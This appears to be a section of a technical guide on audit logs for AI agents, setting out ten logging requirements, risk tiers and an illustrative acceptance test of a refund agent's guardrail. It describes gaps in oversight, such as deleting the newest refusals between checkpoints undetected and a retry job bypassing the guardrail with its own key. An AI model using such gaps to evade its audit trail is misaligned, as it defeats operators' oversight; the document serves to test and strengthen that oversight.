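The international report that lists auditability among ten principles for agents is more general, so an operator still needs specific tests that it can pass or fail. According to the report, the practices behind the principles, and the evidence for them, also vary considerably in maturity.

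### Ten requirements

The table lists ten proposed requirements, each with a test. Under "Basis", "experiment" means somebody has tested the measure or something close to it, "incident" means a real loss showed the need for it, and "judgement" means the requirement rests on reasoning alone. The exact pass marks are all judgements.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope: the actions, policies and records that the log covers | Two reviewers separately sort 50 real actions into covered and not covered | They agree on all 50 | Judgement |
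| Durable storage before high-risk actions | Simulate 59 power cuts under load | Every decision that a client received is in the log | Experiment |
| Unique IDs and sequence numbers | Send 1,000 requests twice each, then delete ten records from the middle of a copy | The log shows 1,000 operations, and the check finds all ten missing numbers | Experiment |
| Paired intent and outcome | Crash the harness 59 times between a payment and its reply | Every outcome is known or listed as unknown, and no customer gets paid twice | Experiment |
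| Declared fail mode | Stop the recorder for ten minutes | Each type of action proceeds or stops as declared | Experiment for the mechanism, judgement for the choice |
| Gap markers | Run 500 searches while the recorder is down | Markers account for all 500 | Experiment |
| Outside checkpoints | Delete the newest records from a copy and re-sign it | The auditor's checkpoint exposes any deletion of records it covers | Experiment |
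| Independent record | Delete ten records from a copy, then match it with the outside record in both directions | The match finds all ten, and someone explains every other mismatch | Experiment, and Zhao's proof |
| Alarm on loss | Block one type of record without warning the staff on duty | A separate system raises an alarm within five minutes | Incident |
| Retention | Request 20 records from the oldest day that the log should still cover, with the policy text they cite | Staff produce all 20, and the hashes match | Incident for the need, judgement for the length |

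The evidence labeled "experiment" varies in strength. Shaw tested durable storage on a complete decision point by killing processes but never cut the power, so the test here goes further.

The alarm has to go off for missing records as well as broken chains. Sharif requires an alert within an hour of a chain break in a high-risk system, but losing the newest records doesn't break a chain. An hour is also a long time, since an agent making 40 decisions a second would make 144,000 in it. A better alarm compares the number of requests with the number of records, separately for each type.

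Zhao wants standards to require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's. Buyers can use the same idea before they sign a contract. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", Zhao suggests asking which record the agent doesn't write.

An operator should repeat the relevant tests after any change to its logging, since several past losses began with one.

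### Matching the effort to the harm

Applying all ten requirements in full to every product search would be wasteful. Sharif's requirements depend on a system's legal class and on how well the agent can prove its identity. The harm an action can do seems a better basis for setting requirements, because one agent may run a search and pay a refund in the same minute.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
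| Example | Product search | Rebooking a delivery | Refund |
| Likely harm from a mistake | The customer asks again | Staff correct it at small cost | The money may not come back |
| Where the record must be before the action | In a buffer | On the local disk | In the decision point's durable store |
| If recording fails | Proceed with a gap marker, up to a limit | Proceed for ten minutes with a marker for each action, then refuse | Refuse |
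| Outside checkpoint | Daily | Hourly | Every minute |
| Match with an independent record | None | Monthly sample | Every payment, daily |
| Keep decision fields for | 30 days | Six months | Two years |

These periods are judgements, and a legal minimum may override them. The level assigned to each example also depends on the data, so a search of patient files would normally belong in the high level.

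Small actions can add up too. An agent that issued 10,000 five-dollar vouchers overnight would give away $50,000, even though each voucher looks like a low-level action. The operator should therefore set the level by the most an agent could do before anyone stopped it, or limit the number of vouchers it can issue.

Storing only some decisions before the action can greatly reduce the number of hash chains needed. Suppose an agent makes 40 refund decisions a second at its peak and runs 20 searches for each. With the 800 searches, that makes 840 decisions a second. Shaw measured a median of 58.5 a second for one customer. At that rate, storing every decision before the action would take 15 hash chains, while storing only the refund decisions would take one.

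The retention period also affects how much storage the log needs. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes up 800 to 2,000 bytes. If the searches ran at their peak rate all day, they would produce 55 to 138 GB of records daily. Keeping 30 days of records would take about 2 to 4 TB, and keeping two years of records would take about 40 to 101 TB.

### An acceptance test for the refund agent

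Suppose a large retailer expects this agent to make up to 40 refund decisions a second. Before launch, the retailer tests a copy of the system with the same hardware and settings, connected to the payment company's test service. An auditor agrees on the pass marks in advance and runs a load generator that keeps its own list of requests and answers.

The log has to store more than 40 records a second, and possibly as many as 120, because each allowed refund produces a decision record, an intent record and an outcome record. A single chain in Shaw's system could add only about 77 records a second, and the slowest run sustained 19.4 decisions a second. The retailer therefore spreads its records over six chains and runs five capacity tests at 60 decisions a second.

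The results below are only an example.

| Test | What the auditor does | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Sends 60 requests a second for an hour, five times | In every run, 99% of answers arrive within half a second and no returned decision is missing | Pass: 99.3% in the slowest run, none missing |
| Crash | Simulates 59 power cuts at 40 requests a second | No returned decision is missing | Pass: none missing |
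| Full disk | Fills the log's disk for ten minutes | No refund runs unrecorded, and an alarm sounds within five minutes | Fail: no unrecorded refunds, but no alarm |
| Deleted tail | Deletes the newest 3,000 decisions from a copy and re-signs it | The last checkpoint exposes the deletion | Pass: exposed |
| Reconciliation | Runs the agent for an hour at 40 requests a second and matches the log with the payment list | The match finds ten planted deletions, and every payment has a decision | Fail: all ten found, but three payments have no decision |

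The crash result means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one such crash in 20 would lose a record. The auditor simulated each power cut with software that discards unflushed data. This tests the database and its settings, but not whether the drive saves data permanently when told to flush it, so the retailer should also cut the power to the real machine a few times.

When the disk filled up, the decision point refused refunds as it should. The alarm failed because the monitoring program saved its alerts to the same disk. In those ten minutes the agent would have refused 24,000 requests at peak load. If new requests kept arriving at 40 a second and the system could handle 60, clearing the backlog would take another 20 minutes.

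The auditor receives a checkpoint every minute, which at peak load covers 2,400 new decisions. Deleting 3,000 decisions therefore always removes some that the last checkpoint covers. The auditor then deleted only the newest 1,000 decisions, 40 seconds after a checkpoint, and no checkpoint revealed the deletion. Comparing the log with the payment list would reveal any missing refunds that the agent had paid, but not those that the guardrail had refused.

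In the reconciliation test, the guardrail made 144,000 decisions and allowed 130,000 refunds, but the payment company listed 130,003 payments. The three extra payments came from a retry job that could bypass the guardrail because an engineer had given it its own payment key. Their share of the total, 0.002%, is a poor measure of the risk because a refund of any size could bypass the guardrail the same way.

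The log isn't ready for refunds. The retailer has to move the alarm to a separate system and revoke the retry job's key, then repeat the full-disk and reconciliation tests. It doesn't need to repeat the crash test, because neither repair changes how the decision point stores records.

### Wording the finding

Zhao provides a worksheet for reporting such results. Besides the claim, the rule and the verdict, it has space for gaps, next steps and questions that no record can settle. Following that outline, the auditor might write:

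> The retailer claims that its guardrail allowed every refund paid during the one-hour test, under version 3 of the refund policy. The auditor compared the guardrail's log with a list obtained directly from the payment company and found that three of the 130,003 payments have no matching decision, which contradicts the claim. A retry job made all three with its own key. Each of the other 130,000 payments matches an earlier "allow" for the same amount. The log lost no returned decisions in 59 simulated power cuts, which does not rule out losses in up to one such crash in 20. No alarm sounded when the log's disk was full. All 14,000 refusals in the test match the load generator's list, but no such list will exist in live use, so someone could delete up to a minute of the newest refusals, at most 2,400 at peak load, without detection. The auditor did not test real power failures or payments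 from other accounts, and did not assess whether the refund policy is a good one.

If the retest finds a decision for every payment, the auditor can report that the claim is supported for payments from the listed account during that hour. The auditor still can't report that the log is complete, because the payment list can't show whether any refusals are missing.
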